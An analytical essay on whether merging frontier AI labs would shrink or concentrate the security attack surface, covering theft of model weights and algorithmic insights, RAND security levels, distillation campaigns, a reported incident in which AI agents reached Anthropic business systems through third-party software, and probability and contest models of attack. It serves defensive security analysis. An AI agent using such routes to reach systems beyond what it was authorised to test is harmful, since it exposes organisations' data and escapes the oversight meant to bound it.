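# Whether consolidating frontier AI work shrinks or concentrates the attack surface

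## What would be consolidated, and what is there to steal?

Consolidating frontier AI means merging the most advanced AI development, which several competing companies now do, into one project under a government, a company or a joint venture. In the United States those companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. People favour consolidation for many reasons, including public ownership, speed in a race with China, and security. Some argue that one project would be easier to defend against spies and saboteurs than several labs. Others answer that one project would draw heavier attacks, and that a single successful attack would give the attacker everything.

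The two sides often use the same words for different things. Merging companies does not necessarily merge their data centres, and stealing a file requires different access from stealing an idea.

### Weights, insights and the ways in

A current AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, is a standard reference on protecting them. It concentrates on weights because nearly all the expense of a model goes into producing them. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and close to $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone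 who stole the weights would avoid the training cost and pay only to run the model. The thief would also need computers and the model's architecture, meaning its internal layout, but may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

A thief can also run the model without whatever limits and monitoring the developer had set up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, points out that thieves face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that push companies to deploy their models safely.

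The other thing worth stealing is the knowledge of how to build such models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study, defines algorithmic insights as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight might be a better architecture, a way to clean training data, a method for refining a model after its main training, or a way to make the finished model cheaper to run. The study notes that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. A rival who learned a year's worth of insights would therefore benefit roughly as much as if it had tripled its stock of chips.

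Weights and insights need different defences. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a defender can keep them on a few guarded servers and watch for large transfers. An insight may fit into a few sentences, and it is found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are a single model that becomes outdated, while a stolen insight can improve every later model the thief trains, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

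The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could try to get in: systems, people, buildings, suppliers and customer access. In 2024, RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. They include exploiting out-of-date software, bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's product and, at the extreme, an armed break-in. For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 ways, six of them new, mostly because people can pass insights on by talking. The list includes former employees and conversations meant to draw researchers out. The workshop participants ranked human spying as their top concern, above hacking. Any estimate of how far a merger shrinks the attack surface therefore has to include people as well as servers.

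### Theft and sabotage

Theft gives the thief the use of an asset, but the owner keeps a copy, can go on using it, and may not notice the theft for years. Sabotage stops the owner from using the asset as intended, whether or not the attacker gains anything else. An attacker might wipe the weights, cut the power to a data centre, or slip corrupted material into the training data so that the model misbehaves. Security specialists class theft as a loss of confidentiality, and sabotage as a loss of integrity (the asset is no longer what it should be) or availability (it no longer works). In what follows, a breach is a successful attack of either kind.

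The distinction between theft and disruption matters because a precaution against one can increase the risk of the other. A spare copy of the weights in a second city protects against a fire, but it is also one more file to steal. "Single point of failure", the phrase that critics of consolidation use most, covers both the fear that one theft would give away all the frontier work and the fear that one act of sabotage would stop all of it.

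Both RAND studies are about theft. The 2024 study leaves out the poisoning of training data, for instance, because it seldom helps anyone steal weights. The security levels in the next few paragraphs therefore measure how hard a model is to steal, and a data centre could score well on them and still be easy to disable.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

A lab's safety depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for systems that can stop it.

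| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for one operation | What the matching level offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts |
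| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 people from varied professions, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most standard operations of this kind |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to stop most such operations |

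Insiders fit awkwardly into OC3. A disgruntled senior researcher has no hacking infrastructure and little money but may already have access to the weights. RAND grouped insiders with syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment.

An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget and ten times the staff of an OC4 operation, and the last column promises less protection against it. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. Such a state could easily run an OC4 operation against every frontier lab. Much of the dispute over consolidation is about whether it would use one of its few OC5 operations on an AI target, and whether a merger would make that more likely. The dollar figures reflect the full price of building the capability, but one more operation costs a state less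 because it can reuse tools and access it already has.

The levels are cumulative. SL1 is mostly ordinary good practice on modern commercial platforms. At SL2, the organisation stores weights only on servers and gathers the copies onto a limited number of monitored systems. SL3 gives fewer people access and requires them to use software that hinders copying. SL4 isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it, so that copying out a file of several terabytes would take a very long time. RAND intended the levels as a benchmark for security teams, not a compliance standard. A lab can be at different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights but only level 2 on the parallel scale for its insights.

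Labs' positions on the scale are only partly public. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

### What merging could mean

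Consolidation could take several legal forms. In a government project, the state employs or directs the researchers, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project. In a joint venture, the labs and the cloud companies that own the data centres pool their work under contract, perhaps with the government as partner or customer. In a corporate merger, one company absorbs the others, and the state need not take part. Any of these could produce a single organisation whose leadership sets common rules for many sites, with the existing campuses and data centres staying where they are.

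The best-known forecast of consolidation is *The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had previously worked at an AI lab. He guesses that consolidation would resemble a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government, similar to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He does not think it has to be literal nationalisation. The labs would agree to merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location.

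The legal form of a consolidation matters less to an attacker than what physically changes. Merging organisations puts the staff under one employer, one set of rules and one security team. Merging buildings puts people and machines behind one fence. Merging copies of the weights leaves fewer places to steal them from. Each of these can happen without the others. Two labs could sign a merger and leave every server where it was, and the new company would then have about as many points of entry as the two labs had together. RAND already asks labs to reduce the number of copies at SL2, and a single lab can do that without merging with anyone.

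Selling models makes it especially hard to consolidate copies of the weights. RAND names five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installations run by outside customers. A consolidated project that kept selling its models would still have most of these. Aschenbrenner wants the data centres that run finished models to be protected as heavily as those that train them, which implies that even his single project would hold weights in more than one place.

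### The two claims

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner bases his security argument on what intelligence agencies have already done. They have broken into air-gapped weapons programmes (ones with no connection to outside networks), altered Google's source code and planted malicious code in software updates. He expects China's leaders to make stealing advanced AI their top priority once they grasp its value, and to commit billions of dollars and thousands of people to it. He argues that no private company could withstand that, because companies cannot subject staff to intense vetting or threaten them with prison for leaks, and they lack the experience of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service. An unnamed security expert he cites estimates that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority,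 and that cutting the chance of theft below 10% would require, more or less, a government project. Aschenbrenner concludes that security alone is enough to justify one.

One anonymous estimate is weak support for such a large conclusion. Aschenbrenner also admits that the government's record is imperfect, and his list of successful thefts includes 22 million security-clearance files taken from the US government. A government could also, at least in principle, provide vetting, legal threats, guarded data centres and the NSA's advice to several labs. His argument therefore shows why the state might have to be involved, but much less clearly why there should be only one project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues hold a more modest version of the same view. They say the top two levels of protection for insights might need support from the national security community, but they do not ask for a merger.

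The opposing claim is that a single project is a bigger target and a single point of failure. If one organisation holds all the best models and methods, a successful theft is worth more, so a rational attacker will spend more on attempting it. If the theft succeeds, the defender has no untouched lab to fall back on. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson raise the concern about heavier attacks in their analysis of a single Western project. That concern is serious, but it depends on attackers holding something back today. If China would attack the separate labs with everything it has anyway, as Aschenbrenner expects, merging them cannot provoke much more.

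The two claims can both be true. Aschenbrenner's is about how likely a breach is once a determined state attacks, while the reply is about how much effort the attacker will make and how much damage one breach will do. A merged project could be harder to break into and still be riskier overall, if attacks on it increased enough or a single breach did enough damage.

### How things stand in December 2026

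Official talk of a single American effort goes back at least to 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to advanced AI (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The commission's wording is about reaching advanced AI first, and protection from theft would have been at most a by-product.

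Calls for public ownership grew louder in 2026. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund that would take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Fox Business, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to take 50% stake in AI companies*). Ma (2026) reported that President Trump hinted he liked the idea of government stakes, while his former AI adviser David Sacks opposed the bill. According to Fortune (2026), Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, told his peers that the momentum was with those who want to nationalise the labs. In August Schneier and Sanders (2026) made an argument from the public good in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (this Sanders is Nathan, not the senator). The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in the autumn. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction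 that oligarchs should not own, and his follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, ruled out rescuing the owners.

Little of this rests on the security argument, and public ownership need not involve a merger. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) lists what the commissioners of the senator's fund would have to promote: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The list does not include protection against espionage, and fair competition requires more than one company.

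The public record shows no consolidated US project. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still train and release their own models. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House has been working with the firms on secret safety measures, an approach lawmakers criticised as "ad-hoc". In mid-September Trump announced a new agency called AI Force, which *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes as a response to industry leaders' statements about slowing AI development. The most recent proposal specifically about security would also keep the existing companies. On 30 November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) urged Washington to treat the labs' security as a national responsibility and no longer as a private business decision.

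Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no documented case as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. However, in 2024 RAND identified one permanent leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its day, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Thieves have also taken things other than weights. By the time Aschenbrenner wrote, US prosecutors had charged a man with stealing AI code from Google.

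The absence of known thefts of model weights is weaker evidence of security than it seems. Most state-grade intruders stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. A theft in 2025 could easily still be unknown, so we can't tell from the public record whether today's separate labs have protected their weights or already lost them.

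Some rivals have copied models' abilities without taking the weights. They used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and requires only a customer's access. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of distilling American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The firms used cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies to hide who was sending the requests. A consolidated project that sold access to its models would also have to guard against distillation.

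## Which parts of the attack surface shrink when labs merge?

Three AI labs have three login systems, three internal networks and three sets of training software. If they merged, they could eventually use just one of each. They would still need about as many researchers and data centres as before.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson discuss the attack surface of a merged project in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which is labelled a rough research note. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) They expect a merged project to have fewer security systems that could fail, and possibly fewer models to protect. But the attack surface grows as a project adds people and buildings, so a large enough single project could have more surface than the labs it replaced.

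Some parts of the attack surface do not depend on how many projects there are or how large they are, because the labs already share them. A flaw in open-source code that several labs use can expose them all at once, and it would expose a merged project too.

| Part of the surface | What it mostly depends on | Effect of a merger that leaves total size unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Login systems, networks, internal software | Number of projects | Shrinks once the old systems are off |
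| Weights kept for training and research | Number of models in development | Shrinks if the project drops some models |
| Weights kept for serving customers | Customer demand | Little change while sales continue |
| Staff with access | Total size | Shrinks slightly as duplicated jobs go |
| Offices and data centres | Total size | Little change |
| Contractors and business software | Both number and size | Shrinks somewhat |
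| Chips, cloud services, open-source code | Shared already | Little change |
| Customer access | Whether the project sells, and through whom | Fewer sellers, or none if sales stop |

### Systems, weights, people and suppliers

A merger helps most with security systems and internal software. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that more complex systems have more attack surface. Thiergart co-leads a cross-industry task force of about 40 people that wants US labs to be able to reach SL5 (the top of RAND's scale), and believes this will require radically simpler systems. One training system is simpler than three, but a merged project gets that benefit only once it switches off the other two. Until then it has to run all three, and probably has to link them so that its staff can work together. Each link gives attackers another way in, so the attack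 surface could well grow before it shrinks.

If three labs each develop a flagship model and the merged project develops only one, two sets of research copies of the weights disappear. But the number of copies serving customers depends on demand, so the same number of users would need roughly the same number of servers, probably in as many places, whether they were using one company's model or three. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops, though labs would probably move away from this. Removing those copies requires a rule and someone to enforce it, whoever owns the lab.

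A merger would remove some duplicated jobs, including a few important ones such as network administrators, who may be able to open almost anything. It would remove far fewer researchers, because most proposals aim to pool them. Thiergart doubts that many researchers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert, and thinks the industry cannot work with US citizens alone or wait for the government's slow clearance process. If that is right, a merged project would employ mostly the same people in mostly the same cities. Aschenbrenner's plan to move a few hundred core researchers to a secure site would shrink this part of the attack surface by giving fewer people access, which a separate lab could also do if it were willing to slow its own work.

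Merging labs removes some suppliers from the attack surface but not others. A merged project needs one payroll provider where three labs needed three, but it still needs builders and maintenance crews at every site. Chips come from the same few manufacturers either way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts how feasible different attacks were for each class of attacker, and the experts gave attacks through software suppliers high scores for every class, even amateurs. Most AI development relies on open-source components, and an attacker can tamper with one or publish a malicious package under a familiar name. The experts thought tampering with hardware was much harder for low-level attackers, because it requires physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

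SiliconANGLE (2026) reported two supply-chain attacks from April of that year. A North Korean attacker put malicious code into Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, and intruders got into the cloud company Vercel through an outside AI tool that one employee used. Merging AI labs would not make Axios safer, but it would reduce the number of organisations that had to respond to the attack, which might save time.

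### When does growth cancel the gain?

A commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's note, calebp, found their point about growth puzzling and argued that the right comparison is between one central project and all the labs together. If total resources stay fixed, the surface will probably shrink, because defenders have to check only one set of software libraries instead of three slightly different ones.

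They replied that they did mean all the labs together, but expected the merged project to be larger. In their toy example, three labs have 100 employees each, and the government merges them to beat China and spends heavily on the new project. It has 1,000 staff, whereas the separate labs would have had 300 in total.

A simple formula covers both positions:

surface = nF + cN

Here n is the number of projects, and F is the fixed surface that each project has whatever its size, such as its login system and internal network. N is the total number of staff, and c is the surface that each person adds, including a share of the buildings. For the toy example, the two arrangements have equal surface when

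3F + 300c = F + 1,000c

which gives 2F = 700c, or F/c = 350.

Merging leaves the attack surface unchanged if one lab's fixed systems expose it as much as 350 employees would. If they expose it more than that, merging reduces the surface even though the staff more than triples, and if less, merging increases it. For a lab with 100 employees, this is a high threshold, because fixed systems would have to make up 350 parts in 450, or 78%, of the lab's whole surface. Neither side of the exchange estimated this number, F/c. But the experts at RAND's workshop ranked human spying above hacking, which makes it hard to believe that people account for less than a quarter of the problem, at least for insights.

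In general, a merger shrinks the surface when F/c is greater than the number of extra staff divided by n − 1. With no extra staff, the threshold is zero and merging always shrinks the surface, so calebp is right given fixed resources. If the project grew only from 300 to 400 people, the threshold would be 50. The disagreement is therefore mostly a political one, about whether a government that merged the labs would also expand them. Only growth caused by the merger counts. If the separate labs would have hired the same 700 people anyway, their surface would be 3F + 1,000c, and the single project's would be smaller, at F + 1,000c.

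Two refinements slightly weaken the case for merging. First, F is unlikely to stay the same when a project becomes ten times as big as each of the old labs. If the merged project's systems had one and a half times the surface of a single lab's, the break-even point in the example would rise from 350 to about 467. Second, the formula leaves out what the labs already share. Suppose F is 500 units, where one unit is one employee's surface, so that the merger helps even if the project grows to 1,000 staff. The total then falls from 1,800 units to 1,500, or by 17%. If chips, cloud services and common code add 2,000 units both before and after the merger, the total falls from 3,800 to 3,500, or by only 8%.

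Software libraries belong partly in the shared category, which affects calebp's example. Suppose three labs each use 1,000 outside packages, of which 800 are common to all three and 200 are used by that lab alone. Together they depend on 1,400 different packages, so a merged project that used 1,000 would depend on 29% fewer. If each team vets every package it uses, merging would cut the number of checks by 67%, from 3,000 to 1,000. Merging would thus reduce the defenders' workload more than the attack surface.

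The formula assumes that every employee and every system is equally exposed, which is false, and it counts ways in without including the probability that an attacker gets through them. It still shows which assumption most affects the answer.

### Secrets that people carry

Algorithmic insights "resist centralization", Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write, because much of the knowledge is in researchers' heads and conversations. Researchers also take their work home, to conferences and on trips, where physical security is weaker than in the office. The RAND team recommends gathering insights into as few places as the work allows, but considers some spread unavoidable.

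Their list of 44 routes to insights, in nine categories, gives a rough idea of how much a merger would help. Ten involve running malicious code, misusing passwords, or defeating or bypassing access controls, and a merger would leave fewer systems on which to try these. Another 25 fall under human spying, physical access, and a mixed category of surveillance and network attacks. Many of these depend on people and places, as with bribery, extortion, listening devices, or a stranger reading a researcher's screen on a train. Of the remaining nine, five are specific to AI systems and four go through suppliers. A tally of routes does not measure risk, since one route could account for most real thefts. But more than half of the routes are in categories where closing down two of three login systems would do little.

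Pooling researchers could also increase the risk of leaks. The RAND team notes that this risk generally rises with the number of employees or contractors who work with an insight. Suppose three labs each have 100 researchers and ten secrets, and everyone knows all of their own lab's secrets. Counting each secret once for every person who knows it gives 3 × 100 × 10 = 3,000 chances for a leak. If the labs merge and share everything, 300 people know 30 secrets, which gives 9,000 chances. A spy who wants one particular secret can now approach 300 people instead of 100.

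This threefold increase assumes that the labs' secrets are all different and that the merged project shares them freely. If the three labs had independently discovered the same ten secrets, merging would not raise the count. The project could also hold the count at 3,000 by letting each researcher see only ten of the 30 secrets (compartmentalisation), but it would then lose much of the benefit of bringing the researchers together, so a project that merged for speed will be under pressure to share them.

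When a researcher leaves one lab for a rival, the rival's staff can learn secrets that a spy might want. A single project would have no domestic rival to lose people to. Some staff would still quit, though, and RAND's experts thought even an amateur could exploit former employees. If three labs merged and shared their methods freely, someone who left would know the methods of all three.

The AI tools that labs use internally could also spread secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a large codebase may show people material they don't have permission to see. If a merged project combined its code and gave everyone the same assistant, a badly set permission would reveal more than it does today.

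### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

An incident made public in October 2026 tests this sorting. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, ran AI agents against Anthropic's systems under a programme that lets outsiders look for and report flaws. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents got in through ordinary third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT. Cathedral's draft report says they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

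Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of business systems, but said it never got to weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was, and Anthropic says Cathedral did not disclose all of its testing. They do not seem to disagree about how Cathedral got in. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, relays Anthropic's account that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, gave up, and went through a business product that Anthropic used.

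Consolidation would probably not have removed this route. A merged project would still have to pay staff, schedule meetings and manage laptops, and it would most likely buy software to do so. It might replace three labs' HR systems with one, which would leave fewer ways in, but Cathedral needed only one. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report on the incident, says that several companies use the same software, and that Anthropic switched it off until the vendors confirmed repairs. It also quotes Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, as saying that outside apps connected to a company's systems are a problem everywhere, though Anthropic could have managed them better.

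A government project that sold nothing could drop its sales software, which would close part of the route. A more direct remedy is to keep discussion of advanced models off any system that ordinary business tools can reach. An intruder who never reaches the weights may still learn something valuable from what researchers say about their work.

### Copying through the front door

The distillation campaigns that NSA, CISA and FBI described in September 2026 used customer access, which a merger could affect much more. According to the agencies, the six firms tried to take the best abilities from each of four American model families, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. They spread their requests across providers so that no single company would notice, and switched automatically to another channel when one was blocked.

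Distillation traffic is easy to miss. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Lawfare reported. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could produce. Distillation also yields less than theft of the weights. A White House memo from April, covered in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), said the copies lack the full capabilities of the American models, though their makers can sell something similar for less.

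If a consolidated project stopped selling access, outside firms could no longer distil its new models in this way, though they could keep using outputs they had already collected. Thiergart lists whether a lab could serve customers at all under SL5 protection as an open question, so very strict security might end public sales even without a merger. Ending sales would mean losing the revenue and public use that come from them.

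If the project kept selling access to its models, distillers could still copy them, but their activity would be easier to see. When a firm sends a million requests to each of four labs, each lab sees only a quarter of them, whereas a single seller could see all four million. For this reason, the agencies recommend that model companies, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records. A merger would combine the model companies' records but not those of the cloud platforms and resellers. It could also help distillers, because a model that combined the strengths of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok would let them copy all of those strengths from one source.

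Much would depend on how the project sold its models. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting a single project's power by allowing many companies to adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. Distillers could then divide their traffic among many sellers again, and each seller would see only its own customers' requests.

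## Is one project less likely to be breached than several?

Suppose a spy agency wants a frontier model and does not mind whose it gets. Three labs have one each, and the agency has a 20% chance of stealing from any given lab over the next few years. Its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance for a single lab and n is the number of labs. All three labs hold out 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time, so the agency gets a model 49% of the time. With five labs it would succeed 67% of the time. A merged project no better defended than one of today's labs would lose its model only 20% of the time.

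This is the simplest argument that one project is safer, and it is fairly strong. Even if the merged project were twice as easy to steal from as each of the old labs, the agency would do worse than before (40%). But the formula assumes that breaches at different labs are independent and that the agency would be satisfied with any lab's model, and neither assumption is quite true.

### Shared weaknesses and second-best models

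Because the labs share code and chip suppliers, one flaw can expose them all. When several targets fall together because they share a weakness, the failure is correlated, and correlation brings the 49% down. Let s be the chance that the attacker finds and uses a flaw common to all three labs. If each lab's total risk is still 20%, the chance of at least one theft becomes

1 − 0.8³ / (1 − s)²

because the shared flaw now counts once instead of three times. With s at 10%, about half of each lab's risk comes from shared flaws, and the combined figure is 37%. With s at 15% it is 29%. If the labs had no weaknesses of their own, s would be 20%, and so would the chance of a theft. Merging them would then make a breach no less likely.

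The attacker's skill can also make failures at different labs correlated. Suppose all three labs had reached SL4 on RAND's scale, and there was a 20% chance that a certain country's best teams could beat SL4. The labs would not face three independent 20% risks, because teams able to beat SL4 at one lab could probably beat it at the others, while less capable teams would fail at all three. The chance of at least one theft would then be about the same with three labs as with one, but a successful attacker would get three models.

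If only the leading lab's model is worth stealing, the chance of theft is 20% however many labs trail behind. Merging then helps only if the new project is better defended than the leader was. If the thief would settle for either of the best two models, the chance is 36%. Weak security at a trailing lab can still matter, because an intruder who gets in can wait there until that lab takes the lead.

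For algorithmic insights, the worst-defended lab matters most. When three labs have each worked out the same training method, a spy can steal it from any of them. If the chances of theft are 10%, 20% and 40%, the spy has a 40% chance of getting it from the worst-defended lab alone and a 57% chance of getting it from at least one of the three. Perfect security at the best-defended lab would lower that total only to 52%.

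### Splitting nine units of defence

So far p has been a fixed number, but in reality it depends on how much effort each side makes. In the simplest contest model, a target with d units of defence that faces a units of attack holds with chance

d / (d + a)

Equal effort gives even odds, and each extra unit helps less than the one before.

Suppose the defenders have 9 units in total and the attacker has 3. If three labs have 3 units each and the attacker sends 1 unit against each, every lab has a 75% chance of holding. All three hold 42% of the time, so the chance of at least one theft is 58%. If the attacker sends all 3 units against one lab, the chance of a theft is 50%. Spreading the attack works better because the first unit sent against a lab cuts its chance of holding from 100% to 75%, while the third cuts it only from 60% to 50%. A single project with all 9 units, attacked with all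 3, loses its model 25% of the time.

These results assume that failures are independent and that labs can pool their defences without loss. The table shows the effect of changing these and some other assumptions one at a time, with the attacker dividing its effort however works best.

| Change to the example | Chance of a theft, three labs | Chance of a theft, one project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 25% |
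| Labs attacked equally hard always stand or fall together | 50% | 25% |
| Merging wastes half the defence | 58% | 40% |
| Each project must first spend 1 unit on fixed costs | 70% | 27% |
| Every lab can have a free copy of all 9 units | 27% | 25% |
| The attacker has 0.3 units | 9% | 3% |
| The attacker has 30 units | 99% | 77% |

Correlated failure helps the separate labs less here than in the simple formula. An attacker who expects the labs' defences to either all hold or all fail gains nothing by dividing effort among them, and so concentrates on one lab, which has only a third of the total defence.

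In the row about free copies, each lab has all 9 units and the chance of a theft is 27%, almost as low as for one project. Merging lowers the chance of a theft by 33 percentage points in the basic example, with about 31 coming from pooling the defence and 2 from having fewer targets. The case for merging therefore depends heavily on whether labs have to divide their defences or can copy them. Attackers can sometimes copy their work too. If they could use 3 units to develop a technique that worked at full strength against every lab, the chance of at least one theft among three labs with 3 units of defence each would be 88%, assuming independent failures.

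In the last two rows, merging does more against the weak attacker, cutting its chance of success by about two-thirds, compared with less than a quarter for the strong attacker. Hadshar and Davidson reach a similar view with a different argument in Forethought's note. They think centralising is more likely to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has far more resources and would also try harder.

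A more general version of the model raises d and a to a power r, which sets how reliably the bigger spender wins. With r = 2 instead of 1, the chance of a breach is 50% for three labs and 10% for one project, so merging helps even more. No one knows which value of r fits AI labs.

### Why defending many targets is hard

Economists call the labs' position a weakest-link problem. *Suicide Terrorism and the Weakest Link* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2009) traces the term to Jack Hirshleifer's image of a circular island whose residents each build a stretch of dike. The lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Hirshleifer's opposite case is the best shot, in which only the most successful effort counts. A thief who would settle for any one model is in the best-shot position. The paper cites the IRA's message after it bombed Margaret Thatcher's hotel in Brighton and failed to kill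 her, which said that she would have to be lucky every time and the IRA only once.

*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. If there are enough fronts, the defender's expected gain after costs is zero, even if it has an advantage at each front. The defender then sometimes spends nothing on defence.

*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) gives the exact condition under which the defender in the contest model above sometimes gives up. This happens when a complete defence of n targets is worth less to the defender than (n − 1) times what a theft is worth to the attacker. With three targets, the threshold is twice the attacker's value, and a defender who values success as much as the attacker does gives up half the time. A defender with a single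 target never gives up, because n − 1 is zero. The model assumes that one defender pays to protect all the targets, whereas separate labs each pay for their own security and may spend even less.

Kovenock and his co-authors tested the theory on 96 Purdue University undergraduates. In each round, an attacker and a defender divided tokens among four "boxes", with instructions that avoided the language of conflict. The defender won 200 tokens for keeping all four boxes, and the attacker won 40 or 80 for taking at least one. Neither side got back the tokens it allocated. In half the sessions, a player's chance of winning a box was proportional to the tokens placed on it, as in the contest model. In the other half, the player with more tokens on a box won it outright. Each student played 40 rounds against changing opponents, took both roles, and was paid in cash based on the results of a few rounds.

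The table gives the attacker's chance of success. The last column extends the theory to a single box, which the experiment did not include.

| Rule for each box | Attacker's prize | Four boxes, predicted | Four boxes, observed | One box, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional chance | 40 | 52% | 51% | 17% |
| Proportional chance | 80 | 74% | 68% | 29% |
| More tokens wins | 40 | 40% | 33% | 10% |
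| More tokens wins | 80 | 69% | 68% | 20% |

Under the proportional rule, defenders with five times as much at stake as the attacker still lost about half their rounds. The theory predicts that a defender with one box would lose far less often and spend about 28 tokens in total instead of 64. The attacker's prize is the same in both cases, but a real merger might change it.

Under the proportional rule, theory predicts that an attacker will spread tokens over all four boxes, but students playing attacker did so in only 24% of rounds with the low prize and 32% with the high one. In more than half of rounds they put tokens on one box or none. Concentrating on one box seems to have been a mistake. Leaving out the heaviest overspenders, Kovenock and colleagues estimate that low-prize attackers who picked one box earned an average of 3.8 tokens a round, against 6.7 for those who covered all four.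 Defenders behaved more as predicted and usually protected every box, although both sides spent too much.

If spies have the same habit as the students, the 50% figure for an attack on one lab may be more realistic than 58%. But a leading cyber power can run an OC4 operation against every lab, so the choice of targets matters mainly for its few OC5 operations. Students dividing tokens for 80 minutes tell us little about how an intelligence agency picks its targets, and nobody in the experiment defended a merged target. Still, the observed success rates were close enough to the predictions to make it believable that defending many targets is a disadvantage.

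### Is one big target easier to guard?

A defender with one dominant target at least knows where to put the guards. Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, propose a measure of how much good a given defence does, which they call defensibility:

D(a,b) = (V(a,b) − V(a,0)) / U

U is the value of the whole system before any attack. V(a,b) is the value left after an attack of strength a against a defence of strength b, and V(a,0) is what would be left with no defence. D is therefore the share of the total value that the defence saves.

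One of their examples uses estimates of the property that terrorists might destroy in ten American urban areas. The total is $719 million, including $413 million in New York. With no defence, the attacker hits New York and leaves $306 million intact. If the defender guards New York, the attacker hits Chicago instead, destroying $115 million and leaving $604 million. Guarding one city therefore saves $298 million, or 41% of the total. Averaged over defences that guard from one to ten cities, defensibility is 53%.

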